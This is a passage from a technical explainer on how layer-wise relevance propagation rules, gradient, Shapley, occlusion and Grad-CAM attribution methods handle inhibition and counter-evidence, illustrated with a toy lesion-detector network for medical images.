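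Deep Taylor decomposition, the main theoretical argument for the z+ rule, makes this subtraction explicit. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by adding up, for each input, the slope times the distance from that point. Montavon and colleagues apply it to one neuron at a time, using a reference point where the neuron is only just off. They find this point by leaving the inhibitory inputs unchanged and reducing the excitatory ones by the same proportion until the neuron's sum reaches zero.

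For J, the surround stays at −5 and the lesion's contribution falls from 6 to 5. The lesion gets a relevance of 1, the size of its change, and the surround gets none. The first 5 units of the lesion's contribution get no relevance because they only offset the inhibition. LRP-0 corresponds to a reference point at which all inputs are close to zero. From there, the lesion's contribution changes by 6 and the surround's by −5. LRP-0 therefore measures how much the lesion adds to J compared with an empty input, whereas the other rule measures how much it adds beyond what its surroundings cancel.

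Repeating the step in the next layer down requires another assumption, that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive and approximately constant factor. Montavon and colleagues reason that this factor depends on the neuron's own activation only indirectly, through two nested sums, but it also contains the surviving share of each neuron above. When a neuron has hundreds of excitatory inputs, changing one hardly affects this share. But the lesion is J's only excitatory input. If its contribution rises from 6 to 10, J's surviving share rises from 1/6 to 1/2, and the factor triples. The approximation is therefore poorest where a small signal is the main excitatory input to a strongly inhibited detector. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, object more generally that the theory equates a neuron's relevance with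 its activation, which they say holds only at the last layer.

Deep Taylor decomposition also provides a rule for the pixels, where contributions can be misleading. For pixel values $x_i$ between a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $h_i$, it divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to

$$q_{ij} = w_{ij}^+\,(x_i - l_i) + |w_{ij}^-|\,(h_i - x_i)$$

where $w_{ij}^-$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. A pixel with a positive weight counts by how far it lies above the lowest value, and one with a negative weight by how far it lies below the highest.

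This rule can assign relevance to a black lesion even though its pixel value is zero. When J detected such a lesion with a weight of −6 and a bias of +6, LRP-0 assigned the 6 to the bias. With this rule, the lesion's $q_{ij}$ is 6 × (1 − 0) = 6. Each healthy pixel has a value of 1 and a weight of −0.05, so its $q_{ij}$ is 0.05 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the lesion gets J's entire relevance of 1. The rule corrects for how the image encodes brightness, but inhibition still reduces J's relevance.

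Excitation Backprop, an explanation method that Zhang and colleagues developed separately, uses the same formula as the z+ rule but interprets the shares as probabilities. At any neuron, the z+ shares are never negative and add up to one, so they can serve as the step probabilities of a random walk from the output down to the pixels. In the example, the walk goes to J with probability 1/9 and from there always to the lesion, so the lesion receives 1/9 of the total, the same share as under z+.

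At a single neuron with some inhibition and no bias, the z+ rule gives the excitatory inputs $s$ times the relevance they get under LRP-0, where $s$ is the surviving share. The factor is $2s$ for alpha-2-beta-1 and $(1+\gamma)s/(s+\gamma)$ for gamma.

| Surviving share | Gamma, γ = 0.25 | Alpha-2-beta-1 | z+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
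| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

After three neurons like J, an excitatory input would keep 1/8 of its LRP-0 relevance under gamma, 1/27 under alpha-2-beta-1 and less than 0.5% under z+. When the surviving share drops from 0.9 to 0.17, the fraction of LRP-0 relevance that the input keeps at a single neuron falls by a factor of about two under gamma and more than five under the other two rules.

### Weights that vary from neuron to neuron

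The alpha-beta rule has a gap that the table at the start doesn't show. K has no inhibitory inputs to receive the −8 that should balance its excitatory share. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that implementations drop the missing part. K would then send 16 to the surround instead of 8, and the whole map would add up to 17 for a score of 9. In their own small network, the map for a score of 6 adds up to 18.

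The LRPN repair is an alpha-beta rule whose weights can differ between neurons. If a neuron has contributions of only one sign, all its relevance goes to those inputs in proportion to their size. K therefore passes on 8, the value in the table. The repair restores conservation everywhere, but relevance can still jump. If a single pixel inhibited K even slightly, K would have contributions of both signs, and that pixel would get about −8 while the other pixels together got about 16. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that such jumps can occur when a neuron receives its first contribution of a given sign.

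The z+ rule has the opposite gap when a neuron is active with no excitatory input. This can't happen in a ReLU network without positive biases, but it can in ConvNeXt-Tiny, which has hidden values of both signs. Where that network adds two negative values, the z+ rule typically lost 45% of the score without the repair and conserved the score with it.

LRP-0 is also a special case of LRPN. Its excitatory weight is one divided by the surviving share, so it is 6 for J and 1 for K. A neuron with more inhibition gets a larger weight, which exactly offsets the inhibition. Gibaru and Nyiri also tested weights that do the opposite. They set α to a neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and β to 1 − α (in the convention with the plus sign). They link this to Hebb's principle that connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger.

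In the example, these weights give J an α of 1/8, so the lesion receives a relevance of 0.125. The other 0.875 goes to the surround with a positive sign because the surround inhibits J. Of the conserving rules covered so far, this one gives the least relevance to a small lesion in an inhibitory surround, and the map would mark that surround as support for the class. Yet it had the highest faithfulness of the rules that Gibaru and Nyiri tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Their photographs mostly show large objects, so high average faithfulness on them does not show how the rule treats a small signal.

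A second method from the same paper, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, adjusts the whole flow of relevance at once instead of one neuron at a time. LRP divides the score between J and K in proportion to their activations after inhibition, 1 and 8. The Sinkhorn method also takes into account each neuron's excitation. In a network this small, the shares are proportional to the square root of excitation times activation, which is √(6 × 1) for the path through J and √(8 × 8) for the paths through K. The lesion then gets 2.11 and the surround 6.89, which restores some of the relevance the lesion lost to inhibition.

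The drawback is that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If J's incoming weights were four times larger and its outgoing weight four times smaller, the network would compute the same function, but the lesion would get 3.42. The z+ result would not change.

### Different rules for different layers

Early applications used one rule throughout the network, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe two problems with this. LRP-0 and epsilon maps of deep networks break up into fine positive and negative specks, because the gradient changes erratically from pixel to pixel. Alpha-beta maps are clean but look much the same whichever class they explain.

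The practice that emerged is a composite of three rules. Epsilon, with a small constant, goes into the fully connected layers near the output, where every neuron receives input from the entire layer below. Alpha-beta, with α at 1 or 2, goes into the convolutional layers. In the lowest layer or layers, the flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_j}\, R_j$$

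where $n_j$ is the number of inputs to neuron $j$. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that composites of this kind localise objects and separate classes better than a single rule.

The flat rule ignores contributions, so on its own it can't single out the lesion in the example. If J and K both have all 101 inputs, the lesion gets 9/101, about 0.09, the same as any surround pixel. The rule works only in layers where a neuron's window is small enough for its position to show where the signal is. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied the flat rule to the three lowest convolutional layers for one photograph, the map showed local features such as fur. When they applied it to all convolutional and pooling layers, the map showed only a coarse patch over the animal.

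The position of this boundary limits how finely small signals can be resolved. When three layers of three-by-three filters use the flat rule, the relevance of one position spreads over a 7-by-7 block of pixels, and the central pixel gets 49/729 of it, or about 7%. A nodule ten pixels wide would still be visible, but a calcification two pixels wide would look like a much wider, fainter spot. When all the convolutional layers of VGG-16 use the flat rule, relevance from one neuron spreads over an area up to 196 pixels across, far wider than either signal.

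Composites also do not change how most of the surround's inhibition is handled. Healthy tissue around a lesion inhibits the lesion's signal mainly in the convolutional layers, where the composite usually applies z+ or alpha-2-beta-1. If J and K are convolutional neurons, a composite with α = 1 still divides their relevance into 1 for the lesion and 8 for the surround. The epsilon rule in the upper layers changes only how much relevance J and K get for a particular class.

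### Ranking by influence instead of sign

Nam and colleagues found that strong positive and strong negative relevance fall on the same parts of an object and cancel each other out. Their method, Relative Attributing Propagation, therefore first assigns relevance by the absolute size of each contribution and then determines what counts as negative.

Nam and colleagues begin at the layer below the output. They replace each neuron's relevance with its absolute value and rescale the layer so that the total stays the same. In each further layer, a neuron passes all its relevance to its excitatory inputs, as under z+. It also passes a second amount, with the same sign, to its inhibitory inputs. This equals its relevance multiplied by the inhibitory share of its total absolute input, which for J is 5/11. The layer below now has too much relevance, so the method subtracts an equal part of the excess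 from every active neuron. Neurons with little relevance then fall below zero.

In the two-neuron example, with the inputs treated as another hidden layer, Relative Attributing Propagation gives the lesion 0.995 and the surround 8.005, which is almost the z+ result. The difference appears when the network includes the texture neuron M, which the lesion inhibits by 4. LRP-0 then gives the lesion 2, alpha-2-beta-1 gives it 2 − 1 = 1, and Relative Attributing Propagation gives it 1.44, because it counts the inhibition of M in the lesion's favour. The method therefore prevents cancellation across neurons, but it does not undo the inhibition of J, whose relevance was only 1 before the method divided it.

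Negative relevance here marks inputs with little influence in either direction, so an input that strongly opposes the class can have positive relevance. In the photographs Nam and colleagues use, the negative areas lie mostly on the background. In a medical image, a faint lesion whose relevance is smaller than the amount subtracted would also turn negative and look like background.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* removes the division by the neuron's sum altogether. In a fully connected layer with $n$ inputs, its rule is

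$$R_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j z_{ij}\, R_j$$

After rescaling to the score of 9, the lesion gets 0.83 and the surround 8.17. The lesion's share is smaller than under z+, although this rule never divides by J's small sum. In LRP-0, that division cancels J's activation, but here the activation remains and scales the lesion's contribution. If the surround were neutral, J's activation would be 6 instead of 1, and the lesion would receive 36% of the relevance instead of 9%.

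This rule conserves relevance only up to a factor, and that factor also changes with the image. In the example, the unscaled map sums to about 32% of the score, or 44% if the lesion contributes 10 instead of 6. Maps of different images can therefore be compared only after rescaling.

### Rules for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many newer image classifiers, break several assumptions of these rules. Like ConvNeXt-Tiny, they have both positive and negative hidden values, and layers that rescale their inputs. They also use attention, which lets each part of the input collect information from the other parts. The network computes the weights for this from the input, and a softmax makes them add up to one.

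Attention can weaken a small signal without any negative contribution. If the patches around a lesion receive more attention, the lesion's weight must fall. This is inhibition by division, as in the local renormalisation layers of older networks. An early solution, in *XAI for Transformers* (Ali et al., 2022), holds the attention weights constant during the backward pass. The lesion then gets relevance for what passed through its reduced weight, and the surrounding patches get no negative relevance for reducing that weight.

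*AttnLRP* (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) also propagates relevance through the weights. It divides relevance equally between two activations that the network multiplies together, and it uses a Taylor expansion to derive a rule for the softmax. Under that rule, a patch that competes for attention can have negative relevance. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish and colleagues, 2025) adds relevance for positional encodings, which represent the location of each part of a transformer's input.

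### Evidence for a rival class

Inhibitory input is easy to confuse with evidence for a rival class, because both can make a diagnosis less likely. Suppose the example network has a second output, "healthy", which receives K's activation with a weight of 1 and nothing from J. Its score is 8, compared with 9 for the disease.

The surround now lowers the disease score by 5 through J, which is counter-evidence, and raises both scores by 8 through K. The effect through K is evidence for the rival class, but it has positive relevance on the disease map because it also supports the disease. If K's weight to "healthy" were 2, the healthy score would be 16 and the network would change its prediction. The disease map would stay the same, because a map of one class's score can't show evidence that acts only on another class's score.

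One remedy is to explain the difference between the two scores, here 9 − 8 = 1. LRP-0 then assigns 6 to the lesion and −5 to the surround. K supports both classes equally, so its relevance cancels and no longer hides the inhibition of J.

In some networks, evidence for one class also inhibits the score of a rival class. Kohlbrenner and colleagues explain VGG-16's predictions for a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a cat, and observe that the network has learned that a dog is not a cat, although its training images had only one label each. The dog's features may then lower the cat score directly, and so can appear as negative relevance on the cat map.

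Contrastive LRP, which Gu and colleagues introduced, compares the map of the chosen class with a map of everything else. They built it because their z+ maps of AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were almost identical for the three most probable classes and for ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred. The method makes one ordinary map, $R$, and a second map, $R_{\text{dual}}$, for an artificial opposite class such as "non-zebra". It keeps only what the first map has in excess:

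$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\ R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

Gu and colleagues construct the opposite class in two ways. The first distributes the score of the chosen class evenly over all other classes and propagates it down. In the example, "healthy" is the only other class, so it receives the disease score of 9, all of which propagates through K to the surround. The original z+ map had 1 on the lesion and 8 on the surround. Subtracting the opposite-class map leaves 1 on the lesion and −1 on the surround. The formula sets the negative value to zero, so only the lesion remains.

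The second way keeps the chosen class's output neuron but reverses the sign of its weights. The opposite class then consists of the hidden neurons that inhibit the chosen output, whether or not they support another class. This version therefore compares evidence for the chosen class with inhibition at the last layer, whereas the first compares it with evidence for rival classes. In the example, no hidden neuron inhibits the disease output, so the second version has nothing to propagate for the opposite class.

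Contrast removes relevance that classes share, which helps a lesion that supports only one of them stand out. It can't restore relevance that inhibition has already removed, so the lesion still gets 1 instead of 6. It can also erase a lesion completely. If the rival class were "benign lesion" and used J and K with the same weights as the disease, the two maps would be identical and would cancel, even though both scores depended on the lesion.

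### The dispute over class-insensitive maps

Gu and colleagues attributed the near-identical maps to the network's switches, meaning which ReLUs are active and which neuron wins each pooling window. The forward pass sets these switches, and relevance can flow back only through the active ReLUs and winning neurons, whatever the class. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) offers another explanation, proving that under the z+ rule, repeatedly dividing relevance into non-negative shares gradually removes the information about where the relevance started.

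A network with two neurons per layer shows the effect. Suppose the first neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 30% to the right one, while the second sends 40% and 60%. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and class B with all of it on the second. One layer down, the left neuron has 70% of the relevance for A and 40% for B. If the lower layers split relevance the same way, the left neuron has 61% and 52% after two layers, and 58.3% and 55.6% after three. The difference between the classes shrinks from 100 percentage points to 30, then 9, then 2.7.

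Negative shares can keep the maps for different classes from converging. If the first neuron sends +3 and −2 to the left and right neurons in the next layer, and the second sends −1 and +2, as might happen under LRP-0, the left neuron has 3 for class A and −1 for class B after one layer, and 11 and −5 after two. The maps move apart, but the growing values also make them noisy.

In the general proof, each layer is a matrix of non-negative shares, and the product of many such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The class can then change only the scale or sign of the map. The proof requires that the neurons' shares overlap. Fully connected layers meet this condition and converge quickly. Convolutions with windows one pixel wide keep positions separate, so convergence happens only within each position. Wider windows fall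 between these two cases. A map can therefore lose information about the class while still showing roughly where the network's activity came from.

Experiments support much of this. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues compared z+ maps of the same photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" and found almost no difference. Replacing the later layers' weights with random ones also hardly changed the maps, even though it completely changes the prediction. Alpha-2-beta-1 converged too, despite its negative shares. Larger values of α and β avoided convergence but produced noisy maps.

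Gibaru and Nyiri later compared the maps for the two highest-scoring classes on 50 photographs. The two maps ranked the pixels almost identically under z+ and alpha-2-beta-1, with a rank correlation of 1.00 after rounding, but the correlation was only 0.76 under LRP-0. LRP-0 relevance passes through the same ReLUs and pooling windows, so these switches cannot fully explain the near-identical rankings, and the result favours the explanation of Sixt and colleagues. Some similarity is reasonable, however, because the two most probable classes for a photograph are often related, such as two breeds of dog.

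Composites address the problem in the fully connected layers, where it is most severe, by using the epsilon rule there. How well this works depends on the network. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, but the deeper ResNet-50 has one, and Sixt and colleagues still found considerable convergence in its convolutional layers under a composite.

Some of the researchers who developed LRP replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that tests with random weights are a poor way to rank explanation methods. A map of pure noise changes whenever the weights change, so it passes these tests easily while explaining nothing. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the activations below them intact. Neurons with large activations are likely to contribute strongly to the new random output as well, so a correct explanation should change only partly.

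This reply weakens the evidence from randomised networks, but neither the proof nor direct comparisons between classes in a trained network depend on that evidence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an interpretation that fits both sides, in which these maps show the input information that the network used in its decision, not whether each input counted for or against a class. Under this interpretation, a bright nodule on a z+ map is a sign that its signal reached the upper layers. Finding out whether the nodule raised the score for "nodule" more than the score for "normal" requires comparing the two classes.

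## How gradient, Shapley, occlusion and class activation methods treat counter-evidence

Many heatmaps come from methods other than LRP. Some methods use gradients, some remove parts of the image, and some average over many ways of removing them. They differ in how they treat the inhibition that a lesion detector receives from its surround, so they give different results for the same neuron.

We can compare these methods using only neuron J from the example network, treating its whole surround as one input. In the active case, the lesion contributes 6 and the surround −5, so J has an activation of 1. In the silent case, the lesion contributes 4.9 and J has an activation of 0. The methods also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information. Here the baseline is zero for both inputs, which gives J an activation of 0.

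| Method | Active case: lesion / surround | Silent case: lesion / surround |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | 6 / −5 | 0 / 0 |
| Shapley values, DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule | 3.5 / −2.5 | 2.45 / −2.45 |
| Occlusion of one part at a time | 1 / −5 | 0 / −4.9 |

The two relevances add up to J's activation in every row except the last.

### Integrated Gradients

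Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients. The method changes the baseline $x'$ into the actual input $x$ along a straight line, averages the gradient over the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

The relevances add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score. Calculating 20 to 300 gradients usually approximates the integral well enough.

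In the active case, at a fraction $t$ of the way along the path, the lesion contributes $6t$ and the surround $-5t$, so J's sum is $t$. J is therefore active along the whole path, the gradient with respect to each contribution is 1, and the lesion receives 6 and the surround −5. In the silent case, the sum is $-0.1t$, so J never switches on and both inputs receive zero. These values match those from LRP-0 and jump in the same way when J switches on.

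Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients for a different problem, saturation. For example, the output of a network that computes $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero even though the input caused the whole rise. Integrated Gradients gives the input its full relevance of 1 because the path crosses the rising part. This doesn't help with J, because its excitation and inhibition grow together and J stays off along the whole path.

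If J had a bias of −5 instead of an inhibitory surround, its sum would be $6t - 5$. J would be active only for the last sixth of the path, so the lesion's relevance would be 6 × 1/6 = 1. Integrated Gradients therefore subtracts a fixed threshold from the lesion's relevance but does not subtract inhibition from the surround, although both reduce J's activation by the same amount.

### DeepLIFT and the Rescale rule

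DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced, works backward through the layers as LRP does. It runs the network on both the image and the baseline and explains the difference between the two outputs. Under its Rescale rule, the part of neuron $j$'s change in activation that goes to input $i$ is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\Delta a_j}{\Delta z_j}\,\Delta z_{ij}$$

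where each Δ is the difference between the image and the baseline. In the active case J's sum and activation both rise by 1, so the ratio is 1 and the inputs get 6 and −5. In the silent case the sum falls by 0.1 and the activation doesn't change, so the ratio and both relevances are zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues say that working with differences avoids the jumps that biases cause in gradient times input. This is true when J has a bias of −5, since the lesion gets 0.1 at a strength of 5.1 and 1 at a strength of 6. But when the threshold comes from another input, such as an inhibitory surround, the ratio still jumps from 0 to 1 as J switches on.

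For a single neuron, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients give the same result, but in deeper networks they can differ. Suppose the lesion contributes 8, the surround contributes −5, and only the part of the lesion's contribution above 2 counts. One network subtracts this threshold of 2 inside neuron J, where it also subtracts the surround's 5. Another subtracts the threshold in an earlier neuron, which passes 6 on to J. J's activation is 1 in both, and the two networks compute the same function. Integrated Gradients gives the lesion 2.67 and the surround −1.67 in both networks. Rescale gives those values for the first network but 6 and −5 for the second, so the amount of counter-evidence on a DeepLIFT map depends partly on where the network subtracts the threshold. Sundararajan and colleagues regard such dependence as a basic flaw of both DeepLIFT and LRP.

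DeepLIFT can also carry positive and negative relevance separately through the network. Sixt and colleagues found that its rule for linear layers mixes the two, and that this mixing prevents the class-insensitive maps they saw under z+. When they removed the mixing, DeepLIFT's maps converged too.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces part of the image with a neutral value and measures how far the score J falls. In the active case, covering the lesion lowers J from 1 to 0, so the lesion's relevance is 1. Covering the surround raises J from 1 to 6, so the surround's relevance is −5. In the silent case, J is 0 with or without the lesion, so the lesion's relevance is 0, but covering the surround raises J to 4.9.

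Each value is the effect of one part while everything else stays in place. The lesion's value of 1 is what it adds to J with this particular surround, and it equals the lesion's z+ relevance. The two values don't divide up the score, since in the active case they sum to −4 while the activation is 1.

The −4.9 in the silent case shows that the surround is keeping a detector switched off, which neither Integrated Gradients nor Rescale reveals. But this score appears only if the covered patch is large enough. If we cover the hundred surround pixels one at a time, each contributing −0.05, J's sum rises only from −0.1 to −0.05 each time, so J stays silent and every pixel gets zero. A patch has to contain at least three surround pixels before J responds.

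Occlusion also misses redundant signals. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs and an output capped at 1, which either input can reach alone. When both inputs are active, removing one leaves the output unchanged, so occlusion gives each a score of zero. If a classifier treated two nodules this way, occluding them separately would highlight neither, whereas Integrated Gradients, Rescale and Shapley values would give each half the score.

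### Shapley values and RevealCancel

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. For a network, the members are the inputs. We start from the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time. Each input's relevance is the change it causes when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders:

$$R_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

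Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. J has two inputs, which can be ordered in two ways.

| Order | Active case: lesion / surround | Silent case: lesion / surround |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion first | 6 / −5 | 4.9 / −4.9 |
| Surround first | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Average | 3.5 / −2.5 | 2.45 / −2.45 |

When the surround comes first, it has no effect because J is already at zero and can't go lower. Treating the hundred surround pixels as separate inputs hardly changes the lesion's relevance, which stays at 3.5 in the active case and falls from 2.45 to 2.40 in the silent one.

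DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule does this calculation inside each neuron, with the positive part of the neuron's input as one member and the negative part as the other. For a neuron with activation function $g$ and a baseline of zero, the positive part $z^+$ receives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(z^+) - g(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(z^+ + z^-) - g(z^-)\big]$$

where $z^-$ is the negative part. For J in the active case this is ½ × 6 + ½ × 1 = 3.5.

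Shrikumar and colleagues developed the RevealCancel rule for cases in which two inputs cancel inside a neuron. Their example is a small network that outputs the smaller of two numbers by calculating $i_1 - \max(0, i_1 - i_2)$. Its middle neuron has one excitatory and one inhibitory input, like J. Rescale gives the whole output to the smaller number, even though the output depends on both, while RevealCancel gives half to each. Integrated Gradients also credits only the smaller number. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and say that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

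Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for whole images, since even 101 inputs have 2¹⁰¹ subsets. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes SHAP, a framework with several approximations. Kernel SHAP estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for a sample of subsets. Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for small components of the network and combines them in a backward pass like DeepLIFT's.

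Image explanations often group pixels into patches called superpixels to save computation, and this grouping can hide inhibition. Suppose one superpixel contains the lesion and 60 of the surround pixels, and another contains the remaining 40. In the active case, their contributions to J are 6 − 3 = 3 and −2, and their Shapley values are 2 and −1. Part of the inhibition cancels inside the first superpixel before the averaging starts.

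### Credit for a lesion whose neuron is silent

In the silent case J passes nothing on, yet the lesion has a Shapley value of 2.45. That value comes entirely from the order in which the lesion is added first. In that order, the method evaluates an image with the lesion at full strength and the surround still at the baseline, where J's activation would be 4.9. Adding the surround then removes the 4.9. Averaging over the two orders halves both changes, so the lesion gets 2.45 and the surround gets −2.45.

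The lesion therefore gets credit for its effect in a counterfactual image where it is present but the healthy tissue around it is gone. This helps show whether the network has a detector that would respond to the lesion in other surroundings. It can mislead as an explanation of the actual prediction, because deleting the lesion from the real image would not change the score.

Sundararajan and colleagues also speculate that these intermediate images could cause artefacts, because they may look nothing like the network's training images. For example, a real network might respond to a lesion on an otherwise blank background in ways that have little to do with how it processes a scan.

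Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale to RevealCancel when the input to a silent neuron is only noise, because Rescale assigns that input zero. In a test on simulated DNA sequences, they got cleaner results by using RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers. An image network would probably detect a small lesion in its convolutional layers, so this combination would again assign the lesion zero if the neuron receiving its signal were silent.

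One clear benefit of the averaging is that it avoids a sudden jump in the lesion's attribution. As the lesion's strength rises from 4.9 to 5.1, its Shapley value rises only from 2.45 to 2.6, whereas its Integrated Gradients attribution rises from zero to 5.1.

### How the baseline defines counter-evidence

So far, the baseline has been a surround that neither excites nor inhibits J, such as a field of black pixels, but no patient has tissue like that. A more realistic baseline is the same scan without the lesion, in which the surround still contributes −5. The surround is then identical in the two images, so every method in the table at the start gives it zero. The methods also all give the lesion 1 in the active case and 0 in the silent case, so they no longer disagree about J.

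Here are the Integrated Gradients values for the active case with three different baselines, none of which contains a lesion.

| Surround's contribution in the baseline | Lesion | Surround |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (blank) | 6 | −5 |
| −5 (the same tissue) | 1 | 0 |
| −8 (more strongly inhibitory tissue) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the surround has positive relevance because it inhibits J less than the baseline's tissue does. The network and image are the same in all three rows, but the surround changes from counter-evidence to neutral to supporting evidence.

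A baseline can also hide the lesion. The version of J that detects a black lesion has a weight of −6 and a bias of +6. If the baseline is a black image, Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to a lesion with a pixel value of exactly zero, because the lesion doesn't differ from the baseline. J's activation on the black baseline is 6, since J responds to the black image as it would to a lesion with no surround to inhibit J. A slightly lighter lesion, with a value of 0.1, gets −0.6 with the black baseline but +0.4 with the healthy scan as the baseline.

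Such a sign change may matter in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, who applied Integrated Gradients, with a black baseline, to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The insides of the lesions had negative relevance and the rims had positive relevance, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Another possible explanation, for lesions darker than the surrounding retina, is that their insides are still brighter than the black baseline.

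*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in medical images, where low intensity can itself be the sign of disease. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, for example, disease can show up as missing pressure waves. A zero baseline matches these gaps, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ removes their relevance where it should be largest.

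Geiger and colleagues say that a good baseline should contain almost no evidence for the class, look like a plausible medical image, and stay close to the image being explained. They generate such baselines with either a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model. The autoencoder compresses the image into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier labels the image healthy, and decodes it. The diffusion model adds noise to the image, then removes it while steering the result towards a healthy image. They compared these baselines with black, white, blurred and random images and with an average over 50 training images, and report that their baselines gave more faithful maps on three medical datasets.

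They also prove that the error of an Integrated Gradients map is at most proportional to the distance between the baseline and the ideal healthy version. This limits the worst case but doesn't guarantee that the closer of two baselines gives the better map for a particular scan.

For small lesions, the method also requires the generator to detect and remove the lesion. If it copies a faint ten-pixel nodule into the "healthy" image, the two images are identical there, and the nodule gets no relevance however strongly the classifier responded to it. Even with a perfect healthy baseline, the lesion in the active case gets a relevance of only 1, the amount left after inhibition.

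Shapley values depend on a similar choice about what replaces a missing input. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by averaging over the missing input's likely values, given the inputs that are present. To make this practical, they usually assume that the inputs are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two versions agree only if the inputs are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

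The difference is large for J. Suppose the surround contributes −5 in every training image and one image in ten has a lesion of strength 6. J's average activation is then 0.1. Knowing that the lesion is present raises the expected activation to 1, while knowing the surround doesn't change it. The lesion therefore gets 0.9 and the surround 0, instead of 3.5 and −2.5 with a blank baseline. If the lesions had a strength of 4.9, J would stay silent and both inputs would get zero, whereas a blank baseline would still give them nonzero credit.

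Sarpong and Commey conclude that every such method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them in studies. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, doesn't go back to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually apply it to the last convolutional layer. Each channel of this layer is a grid of activations from copies of the same neuron, and in VGG-16 the grid has 14 by 14 positions. With $A^k_p$ as the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, and $P$ positions in total, the method calculates

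$$\bar g_k = \frac{1}{P} \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad M_p = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \bar g_k\, A^k_p\Big)$$

and enlarges the grid of values $M_p$ to the size of the image. A small signal can get lost or blurred at several points in this calculation.

Before the calculation starts, the activations contain the effects of inhibition from all the layers below. If J is a neuron in the last convolutional layer, its activation is 1 in the active case and 0 in the silent case, and multiplying that 0 by a weight still gives 0. The map also has no separate value for J's surround, because J's whole activation is assigned to J's position in the grid.

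**Averaging the gradient over positions** gives each channel one weight for the entire image. Suppose J's channel is active only over the lesion, where the gradient is 1, and the gradient is −0.01 at the other 195 positions. This could happen if the same pattern is usually harmless elsewhere in the body. The lesion raises the score by about 1, but the channel's weight is (1 − 1.95)/196, or about −0.005, so the lesion's support appears as counter-evidence.

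Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and proposed multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead. Their method, HiResCAM, would give the lesion its value of 1. They prove that HiResCAM marks exactly the positions that raise the score if the network has only one fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer. VGG-16 has three, so the proof doesn't cover it. In networks that average each channel over all positions before a single final layer, the gradient is the same everywhere in a channel, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical maps.

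Summing the channels can give a negative total at the lesion's position, because other channels there may respond to healthy texture and lower the score. If J's channel contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and a texture channel contributes 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2, the total is −0.2.

Grad-CAM sets negative values in its map to zero, so those positions look the same as empty background. Selvaraju and colleagues do this to show only what supports the class, and they expect negative pixels to belong mostly to other objects in the image. They also found that the method located objects less accurately without this step. In a scan, though, the negative evidence may lie in the same grid cell as the lesion.

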